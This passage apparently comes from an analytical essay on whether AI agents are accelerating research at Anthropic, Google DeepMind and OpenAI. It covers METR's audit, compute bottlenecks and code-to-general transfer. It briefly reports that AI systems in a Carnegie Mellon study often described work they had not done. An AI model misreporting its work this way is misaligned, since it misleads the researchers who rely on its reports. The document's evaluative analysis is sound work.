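Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A larger study avoids some of these problems. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports on 936 studies that AI agents produced in 12 weeks. The agents mostly chose their own hypotheses within themes set by people. In a blind comparison with human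 preprints, their work scored higher for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty and significance. Twenty per cent of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89 per cent of the human papers. At least some of these ratings came from language models, which may be poor judges of significance.

A smaller experiment, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), had a similar result. A coding agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers, which AI reviewers rated low on novelty and generality. Changing the one or two sentences that set the research area also changed the kind of research the agent produced, so a little human direction may have a large effect.

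The choice of models is another possible explanation. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company restricts what that model can do in AI research. But newer models have had similar difficulties. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, Inc. Russia reported. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who posed the problems. Most failed an integrity check, often because they described work that the system had not done. Astra had the most papers that passed, 11 of 15, but it was also the judge, and the scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. When Epoch AI tested six models on its own work tasks, none reached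 the standard expected of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

Better software around the models might help more than better models. A reader of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by members of the same team, pointed out that an agent's ability to keep to a budget and stop exploring at the right time depends on this software as well as on the model. The team tried to improve the software, with little success even when they asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to redesign it, but they spent far less on this than a lab could.

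The strongest reason for caution is that no lab has to leave the choices to its agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents complete fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Its researchers, however, can direct the agents and discard what fails. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that staff who worked on GPT-6 Astra credited most of its core ideas to people, though one pre-training researcher said an agent had suggested important ideas. With this division of labour, better agents let each researcher test more ideas, which helps a lab most if its researchers have ideas worth testing.

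Anthropic argues that labs may not need much judgement, because big new ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The company's own alignment experiments support this for problems with short tests and reliable scores. Kirgis and colleagues accept that they do not know how much of frontier development consists of such problems. They expect agents to bring fast gains on narrow tasks, such as making AI systems more efficient, but do not expect those gains alone to cause explosive progress.

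Agents' judgement may also improve. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview, a few months later, reached 64 per cent. The researchers' choices were easy to beat because Anthropic had deliberately selected bad ones. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence that models' judgement is improving than that it is already good.

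A lab might be able to train judgement by rewarding agents for work that passes AI review, if AI reviewers like those in the shadow evaluations can detect poor research. But both papers those reviewers rejected were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers had detected this or would have rejected any paper. If judgement can be trained, a lead in coding could become a lead in research as a whole. For now, these experiments suggest that a coding lead mainly gives a lab more finished experiments for each good idea.

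### A proposed test of the compute bottleneck

Running more experiments also takes more chips, and none of these studies measured how much a chip shortage would slow the agents down. The statistical studies could not settle this either. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, therefore proposed measuring the effect directly.

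Their estimates of r, the returns to software research, are all above 1, but r may fall below 1 if the supply of chips stops growing. If compute accounts for about two thirds of research effort, more labour can then contribute only through the remaining third, which Ho and Whitfill calculate would cut r to a third of its value. Even an estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 0.6, and progress would slow down. The calculation corresponds to ρ = 0 in the growth models, and a negative ρ would slow progress even more.

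The proposed experiment would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much they improve AI software. Chips, staff and money tend to go together in ordinary data, and random assignment would separate the effect of chips from the other two. If researchers with small budgets found almost as many improvements as the rest, compute would be a weak bottleneck, and a lab with excellent agents could do well with fewer chips. If they found far fewer, better agents would mostly add to the number of experiments waiting for compute.

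A second experiment would test whether improvements found in small training runs also work in large ones. In *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson also treats this question as central to the dispute. Ho and Whitfill want a third set of experiments to measure how much of past progress came from better data.

Agents would make the first experiment easier to run. Chen and colleagues started 60 comparable runs to test the value of human ideas, and researchers could start a similar set with different compute budgets. The results would show how compute limits agents, which may differ from how it limits people. However, such a trial suits short tasks, and compute matters least on those.

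Ho and Whitfill also caution that testing an improvement at the largest scale takes a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford, and that even good data could be used in a flawed model of how research works. One commenter doubted that the trials would add much to existing machine-learning research, and would rather study which research tasks are hardest to automate.

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues and by Patel and Han cover parts of the programme. They measured how gains depend on scale and data, but only with small models, and neither varied how much compute the researchers had. It is unclear whether anyone has run the trial that assigns compute budgets at random. A frontier lab could run it most easily, since it already divides its chips among competing research teams and could test the winning ideas in its next large model.

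## Measurements of acceleration inside the labs

A lab can also look for acceleration directly, by checking whether its models improve faster than they used to. Measuring the whole lab captures the effects of waiting for chips and choosing experiments, which tests on single tasks mostly leave out. But it requires data that companies keep secret, such as the scores of unreleased models. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine such data, and METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published only their own figures, which measure different things.

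### METR's access to Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and met often with the two Anthropic researchers METR believes know the most about measuring acceleration there.

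Anthropic supplied most of the data that METR asked for. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and the amount of code that some research teams produced, according to a METR summary that appears in thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it relied on the scores that Anthropic supplied. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capability and safety work.

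METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic had conflicting interests in the result. It was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and investors like rapid progress. But its chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down, which gave the company a reason to understate the acceleration.

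In return for access, METR agreed that Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Faster growth on Anthropic's index

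The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This result depends heavily on unreleased models. METR could put them on the same timeline as public models by using the date when most Anthropic employees gained access. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October.

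Results from newer models make a lasting change in the pace of progress more plausible, though three models over a few months are a short record. From public models alone, thezvi writes, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that this jump raised the length of task a model can complete half the time from about 12 hours to 87 in two months. A single jump would raise average growth for a while, but the average would fall again as ordinary progress followed. Adding the newer models raised it instead. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. METR's figure is higher because it includes later models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)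 explains.

The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. An index of this kind also has to convert correct answers into points, which requires an assumption about how hard the questions are. The harder the hardest questions are assumed to be relative to the rest, the more points a model gains when it starts to solve them. When METR varied this assumption, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most versions fitted the data about equally well.

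When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. No public evidence shows which explanation is right.

The period before October 2025 may also be a poor baseline. METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the lab's normal pace was 25% faster than the pace METR measured, an apparent 1.9-fold acceleration would shrink to about 1.5-fold. A lab that starts behind can also seem to accelerate while it catches up by adopting methods its rivals already use.

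Finally, the index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on work that has no quick test. METR also lists possible errors in the other direction. Growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in the models' practical effects, and some growth rates seem to have risen further very recently. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, and once a model answers nearly every question, further improvement hardly shows. METR has the same problem with public models. Two weeks later it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure".

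### METR's overall estimate

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded, from all the evidence they saw and not just the index, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and some of the team disagreed with them. The majority were less sure how far the acceleration extended to broad or loosely defined work, which makes up much of what an AGI would have to do.

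METR had good reasons to expect less. It argues that a marked acceleration would probably require other inputs to grow unusually fast, much as economists argue with their growth models (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). Ryan Greenblatt, who had studied the question closely, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi.

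METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This counts against the view that bottlenecks will soon stop AI from speeding up research. However, METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its final assessment. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence was.

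The finding also leaves most of the compute objection unanswered, because a shortage of chips can slow research without stopping it. In the growth models with ρ at 0 and equal weights, for instance, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort only tenfold if compute stays fixed. A lab in that position would see no sign of a hard limit, but would still benefit greatly from more chips.

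### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If Anthropic now works at twice its old pace, that share means it would work at 1.2 times its old pace without the additional AI help. The help therefore makes the lab about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. At the same share, the gain from AI would be about 1.2-fold if the overall acceleration is 1.3-fold, and about 2.1-fold if it is 3-fold. These figures leave out whatever AI contributed before October 2025, although Anthropic's engineers already had Claude Code by then.

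The 80 per cent figure is a judgement, and Anthropic redacted much of the basis for it. The unredacted text shows that METR ruled out one other possible cause, weighed others, and checked whether staff accounts were consistent with a large effect.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic kept increasing its training compute, but steady growth in compute should produce steady progress, so compute could explain a faster pace only if its growth had sped up. METR could check for this because it had data on training compute in many of the relevant domains. The public version does not include enough of these data for readers to repeat the check.

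This conclusion concerns training compute, but a lab can also speed up by using more chips for experiments. The public findings do not show whether Anthropic did so. If it did, part of the gain that METR credits to AI may have come from the extra chips, or from the chips and AI together, since agents that write more experiments are useful only if there are enough chips to run them. This matters for the argument about a coding lead because a rival can buy chips.

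Hiring is another possible cause of the speed-up. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much to credit to AI. METR had data on headcount and on which employees had contributed to which advances, which should have helped it separate the effects of hiring from those of AI, but the public cannot see how it did this.

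Another researcher gave the best public description of how AI helps. The researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI help they now try far more. If this is typical, implementation was holding back research at Anthropic, as the second step of the argument requires. METR also heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

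METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role when Anthropic sped up in late 2025, and that AI's role grew afterwards. If so, AI became the main cause while the index kept climbing. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether this happened or the original causes simply continued, so METR's conclusion depends on its interviews and on internal data.

This caution is necessary because a new training method can speed up progress without any recursive self-improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Three of the measures had clearly accelerated, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models probably do not explain Anthropic's change by themselves,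 because the first of them appeared well before October 2025 and so contributed to METR's baseline too. But Anthropic may have found other methods since then that outsiders don't know about.

### Staff polls

Anthropic's employees report gains much larger than twofold. In informal emoji polls on Slack, their average estimate in October was that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

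METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's surveys in a May review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how badly people judge their gains from AI. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes the earlier estimate that Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive. It argues that this estimate, read literally, means Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff lost all AI help but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

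Even if the poll answers were accurate, they would be compatible with METR's much lower estimate. In Ho and Whitfill's simple calculation, for example, compute accounts for two thirds of research effort. With compute fixed, 12 times the labour raises research effort only 2.3-fold, and 6 times the labour raises it 1.8-fold. Under these assumptions, the doubling that staff reported between Mythos 5 and its successor would make research about a quarter faster. A lab's pace may therefore depend little on whether its assistants are good or excellent, although the calculation does not make the polls reliable.

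### Code written by AI

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. The company also reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Tom's Hardware points out that these figures are self-reported and unaudited, and came out days after Anthropic filed to sell its shares.

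The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of the speed of research because it doesn't show how much code a lab produces. If AI writes 80 per cent of the code, the lab may be producing the same amount as before, with people writing only a fifth of it, or five times as much, with people writing as much as ever. When the share is already high, a small rise can also mean a large increase in output. If people keep writing the same amount, total output doubles when the share rises from 80 to 90 per cent, but grows by only an eighth when it rises from 10 to 20 per cent.

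Anthropic's published figures do not show whether its engineers write more or less code themselves than they used to. If an engineer now merges eight times as much code and Claude writes 80 per cent of it, the remaining 20 per cent is 1.6 times what an engineer used to produce in total. Yet Anthropic describes engineers who mostly direct and review the work instead of typing it. For engineers to be writing less than before, Claude's share would have to be above 87.5 per cent, which it may well be, since Anthropic gives the figure only as "over 80".

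A count of all the code is more informative, though it still measures quantity. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. It says it does not reward people for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad code. But agents may write longer code than people do, or code for tasks nobody would have bothered with before. In the field studies of ordinary programmers, very large increases in lines of code led to only about 30 per cent more releases.

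Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless calculates from the eightfold increase that coding agents alone more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher accomplishes, assuming each new line is as useful and as concise as an old one. He got this result under each of several standard economic models. For example, suppose research output depends equally on coding and on everything else, with each partly able to replace the other, as in the growth models when ρ is 0. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If coding has a weight of only a third, output doubles.

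Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did. The weakest assumption is that the new lines of code are as useful as the old ones. If half of the new lines add nothing, the useful increase is fourfold, and the same formula with equal weights gives exactly 2. His result also applies to one researcher with enough compute, so the lab as a whole may gain less.

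In September 2026, Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which comes closer to measuring research. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. In comments quoted by thezvi, Benjamin Todd extrapolated the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

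This forecast is less reliable because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and because half a year is a short trend from which to predict the next year and a half. Automation may also begin with the work that is easiest to hand over. The index is consistent with METR's interviews, since Claude can lead work under human supervision and still not have made an important contribution entirely alone. But a quarter of the work may be much less than a quarter of what limits progress. If Claude did that quarter instantly and the rest took as long as before, the share-of-time formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35.

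### Anthropic's lower estimates

Anthropic had publicly suggested a smaller effect. In its August 2026 risk report, it wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident of this because models had begun to saturate its most concrete tests. In September, Anthropic still saw no sustained twofold acceleration, and it put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

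The figures differ partly because Anthropic and METR compared different things. As Benzinga describes the August statement, Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared the pace in October with the pace in an earlier period, whatever the cause of the change. By the calculation above, if the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the acceleration, the recent AI help produced a 1.7-fold gain. Both statements can therefore be true, although AI help from before October 2025 would have to be added to the 1.7 and could bring it near 2.

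Newer models explain another part. As they were added to the calculation, the estimates rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then to 1.9 within about six weeks. Most of this rise probably reflects better information about the past year rather than a change of pace in those weeks. The word "sustained" also sets a higher standard, and because only a few models had followed the Mythos jump, a cautious company could reasonably have waited for more.

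But Anthropic also told the public less than it knew. In the private version of the August report, its central estimate of the acceleration was a factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

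Anthropic's safety policy includes thresholds for faster research, so it matters whether the figure is just under or just over 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that, based on her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

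### The dispute over the redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published, in a post reprinted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic made them because the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and because publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would add to the risks that worry METR. He thought the redactions were the right decision but said the company was still weighing it. He promised Anthropic's own analysis of its speed, including where the company stood against its safety policy,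 "in the coming weeks".

If McCandlish is right that describing the causes would help rivals to accelerate, at least some of the advantage comes from methods that other labs could use with their own models. An advantage that came only from a better coding model would be much harder to pass on in a report. McCandlish did not say how much of the advantage comes from methods and how much from the model, and a company planning a share sale has other reasons to keep its methods secret.

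Critics mostly objected to the secrecy rather than the estimate. METR itself wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence had several possible interpretations, which left researchers at both organisations very unsure. It also disclosed that criticising redactions could cost it access to companies in future. Brinsa objects most to the delay, arguing that if a model helps build its successor, oversight has to happen before an advance inside the lab is disclosed, while outsiders are still looking at an older generation of models. thezvi praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all but wanted fewer redactions, and he repeated the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena the company.

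METR's account of the unpublished evidence is some reason to think its case is stronger than the public part, because METR had no payment at stake and its staff had not expected so large an acceleration. But even a reader who trusts METR entirely can only place the acceleration somewhere between 1.3 and 3.

### Google DeepMind's figures

In its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote more than 75 per cent of its code. The company also looked for acceleration in a capability index, as METR did. The index had recently grown by 0.118 points a month, about 1.3 times the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. iXBT described the result in its headline as no acceleration.

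That summary is too strong, because a non-significant result means that chance could have produced the difference. Monthly growth rates calculated from a handful of models are so noisy that a real acceleration can easily fail the significance test. Google DeepMind's data are therefore compatible with an unchanged pace, and may also be compatible with an acceleration well above 1.3.

The comparison with Anthropic shows that the share of AI-written code is not enough to determine how much a lab has accelerated. The two companies report similar shares, over 75 and over 80 per cent, but the central estimates of their acceleration are 1.3 and 1.9. Either the estimates are too rough to compare, or labs can use AI to write similar shares of their code and gain very different amounts from it.

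### OpenAI's figures

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. In November it reported that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours had risen from 23 to 46 per cent. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

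Success rates measure what agents can do, but the time they save also depends on what happens when they fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that a task takes a researcher three hours by hand and that checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. At a success rate of 23 per cent, the researcher still has to do most tasks by hand and spends an average of 2.8 hours per task, which is hardly a saving. At 46 per cent, the average falls to 2.1 hours, making the work about 1.4 times as fast. If checking took an hour and a half, using the agent would take longer than doing the work by hand, even at 46 per cent.

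OpenAI also asked researchers to weigh their coding agents against compute, and reported that they would give up 30 per cent of their team's compute to keep the agents for three months. This is a better question than how many times faster AI makes them, because it compares AI with compute, whose contribution they also feel every day. It also addresses the central disagreement between those who expect coding to decide the race and those who expect compute to.

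The answer suggests that agents produce a moderate gain in research output. If output rises in proportion to compute, a 30 per cent cut in compute reduces output by 30 per cent, and agents must raise output by about 43 per cent to make up for it. If compute has the two-thirds weight used in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the required gain is 27 per cent. Both figures are minimums, because researchers who would give up 30 per cent of their compute to keep agents might give up more. They are far below a 12-fold gain per person, and below the 1.7-fold gain implied by METR's central estimates for Anthropic. But the choice was hypothetical, and three months without agents may do little harm if a team can postpone the work that needs them.

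The answer also shows that agents can be worth a lot of compute. A lab with better agents could match a rival that has more compute, if its agents are sufficiently better. However, OpenAI's question compares having coding agents with having none, while a frontier lab in a race faces a choice between its own agents and a rival's slightly better ones. That difference is probably worth much less than 30 per cent of the lab's compute.

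### Whether the lab known for coding is accelerating more

Anthropic has the strongest reputation for coding, so if a coding lead speeds up research, it should be accelerating more than its rivals. The published figures look like this:

| Lab | Measure | Result | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Growth of AECI since October 2025, relative to before | 1.9× (1.5–2.8×) | METR, from Anthropic's data |
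| Anthropic | Pace of progress on well-specified tasks, relative to March 2024–October 2025 | About 2× (1.3–3×) | METR's judgement |
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that AI wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% to 26%, February to August 2026 | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| Google DeepMind | Monthly growth of a capability index | 0.091 to 0.118 points (1.3×), not significant | Google DeepMind |
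| Google DeepMind | Share of code that AI wrote | Over 75% | Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI | Agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours | 23% to 46% | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Team compute that researchers would give up to keep coding agents for three months | 30% | OpenAI |

Only the two index estimates, 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.3 for Google DeepMind, measure similar quantities. The gap between them is in the direction Brin's argument predicts, but it may not be real. Anthropic's interval begins at 1.5, other reasonable versions of METR's analysis give estimates as low as 1.1, and the version with all developers' models gives 1.4, close to Google DeepMind's figure. The indexes use different benchmarks and scales, and the companies chose different periods. METR also included models that Anthropic had not released, which raised its estimate. If Google DeepMind's calculation left such models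 out, it would have missed the most recent progress.

There is no comparable figure for OpenAI. A doubled success rate can't be converted into a doubled growth rate for an index, or the reverse. OpenAI's published figures therefore don't show whether its research is accelerating more or less than Anthropic's.

In an outside audit, METR questioned Anthropic's public estimate and found it too low. Nobody has published an investigation of similar depth at the other two companies, whose estimates could be too low for the same reasons, or too high. Comparing Anthropic's audited figure with their unaudited ones could therefore make Anthropic look faster only because its estimate was corrected.

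The lab with the larger acceleration is not necessarily improving faster, either, because each figure compares a company with its own past. If one lab goes from gaining 10 points a year on a common index to gaining 20, and a rival goes from 18 to 22, the first has accelerated far more, but the rival is still improving faster. This is a serious possibility for Anthropic, because METR suspects that the company's earlier progress was unusually slow.

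If better measurements did show Anthropic pulling ahead, it would still be unclear how much its coding models contributed. METR's 80 per cent covers all of Anthropic's use of AI in research, compared with its use before October 2025. A lab with somewhat weaker models would get much of the same benefit, so the coding lead accounts only for the difference. The closest evidence on the size of that difference would be the acceleration of a lab that does similar research with worse coding agents, and the only published figure of that kind is Google DeepMind's uncertain 1.3.

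## Whether skill at code carries over to general ability

METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration applies mainly to well-specified tasks, which are common in programming. A lab with the best coding model could turn that lead into general ability in two ways. Training on code may make a model better at other things, which researchers call transfer, or coding agents may speed up the research that improves models at those other things. The second way does not need transfer, because agents could build accounting exercises to train the next model even if training on code did not improve a model's accounting.

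In June 2026, Brin claimed that training on code helps with mathematics "and vice versa". He offered no measurements, and he noted that Google still needs a specialised model for protein folding. Researchers have tested whether such skills transfer between domains, mostly on small open models, with mixed results.

### Code in pre-training

Labs were mixing code into their pre-training data before anyone had carefully measured how it affected other skills. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained 64 models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters on different mixtures. A model trained first on equal amounts of code and text, and then mostly on text, scored 8.2 per cent higher on reasoning in ordinary language and about 4 per cent higher on factual knowledge than a model trained on text alone.

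More code did not always help. Among models trained on the same mixture throughout, reasoning was best with 25 per cent code, 3.4 per cent above a model trained without code. A model trained only on code was 18 per cent below the model without it. Factual knowledge fell as code replaced text, by 3 per cent when the mixture was 25 per cent code and by 31 per cent when it was 75 per cent. The best mixture for programming was therefore not the best one for general ability.

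This kind of transfer gives no lab much of a lead, because every lab can add code to its training data. Meta, for example, raised code's share from 4.5 per cent in Llama 2 to 17 per cent in Llama 3. A lab with better coding models might still benefit, because those models could write better code to train on. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the web code in an all-code mixture with machine-written, formally verified programs, language reasoning improved by 9 per cent. It is unclear how much such programs would help a frontier model that already learns from vast amounts of good text.

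### Reinforcement learning on code and mathematics

Much of the recent progress in coding comes from reinforcement learning, so whether skills learned at this stage carry over matters more for the present race. *SWE-RL* (2025) reports an encouraging early result. It applied reinforcement learning to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using only the task of fixing reported problems in open-source software, and the model also improved at mathematics and general language understanding.

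Broader tests found that the gains carry over mainly to closely related fields. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a small model, one on mathematics, one on code and one on subjects that depend on knowledge, using 40,000 problems for each. Training on mathematics or code helped with the other, but not with fields such as law, finance and medicine. The researchers also compared 18 public models with their versions before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points in the fields the training covered and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. One coding model gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 in other fields.

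The training method explains part of the damage. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics in two ways. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation, from 45.7 to 53.2. Training it to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions lowered the average to 21.1. But more than half of the gain from reinforcement learning came from one conversational test, and the score for following instructions hardly changed. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserves other skills but improves them only a little.

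Transfer may also depend on a model's earlier training. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Each raised its mathematics score by 18 to 26 points. Its score on logic problems reached 98 per cent after training on logic, but no more than 33 per cent after training on any of the others. Yang and colleagues suggest that pre-training had covered mathematics heavily and logic problems hardly at all, so almost any further training brought out mathematical skills the model already had. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) offers the same explanation for transfer between mathematics, code and science. If this explanation is right, training on code can bring out general abilities a model already has but will not give it new ones.

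The two directions of transfer in Brin's "vice versa" also differ. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models learned to pick the best of several candidate answers. Practice on mathematics improved their picks on code, but practice on code helped little with mathematics. *ROSS* (2026), which retrains models on their own earlier attempts, reports a similar contrast. The model retrained on mathematics improved on every code test, while the one retrained on code lost 1.8 points on one mathematics competition and gained 1.6 and 2.7 on two others. The evidence is weaker for transfer from code to mathematics, the direction that matters for a coding lead.

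Even within coding, skill at one task does not always carry over to another. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) reports that practice at writing short scripts did not carry over well to fixing problems in a whole code repository, and helped less than practice at writing documentation.

Training on longer coding tasks may teach more general skills. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained an open model with a trillion parameters on 1,700 tasks written by experts. The model improved on all six coding benchmarks they tried, including one that requires building complete systems over many hours. Before training, it often built most of a feature but missed a requirement, or tested only the cases its code already handled. It avoided these mistakes on the tasks it solved only after training, and Mehta and colleagues conclude that it had learned "a way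 of finishing work".

That would be valuable well beyond programming, since an accountant also has to meet every requirement and check the result. But Mehta and colleagues tested only coding, and they work for the data supplier Surge AI. Their group's earlier work also found transfer in the opposite direction, where training on office tasks alone raised a model's score on a hard coding benchmark from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a training recipe that teaches general tool use before coding and search. Both suggest that agents have a general skill at long tasks, but a lab can apparently teach it without being ahead in code.

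### What benchmark scores have in common

The models that program best also tend to do well at nearly everything else, which may seem at odds with these experiments. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

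These correlations could arise without transfer. Suppose every lab trained its models in law and programming separately, training in one did not help the other, and models improved at both each year. Newer models would beat older ones at both, so the two sets of scores would correlate strongly. Epoch AI points out that a wide range of release dates inflates its figures. It adds that current models do differ on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on METR's time horizons.

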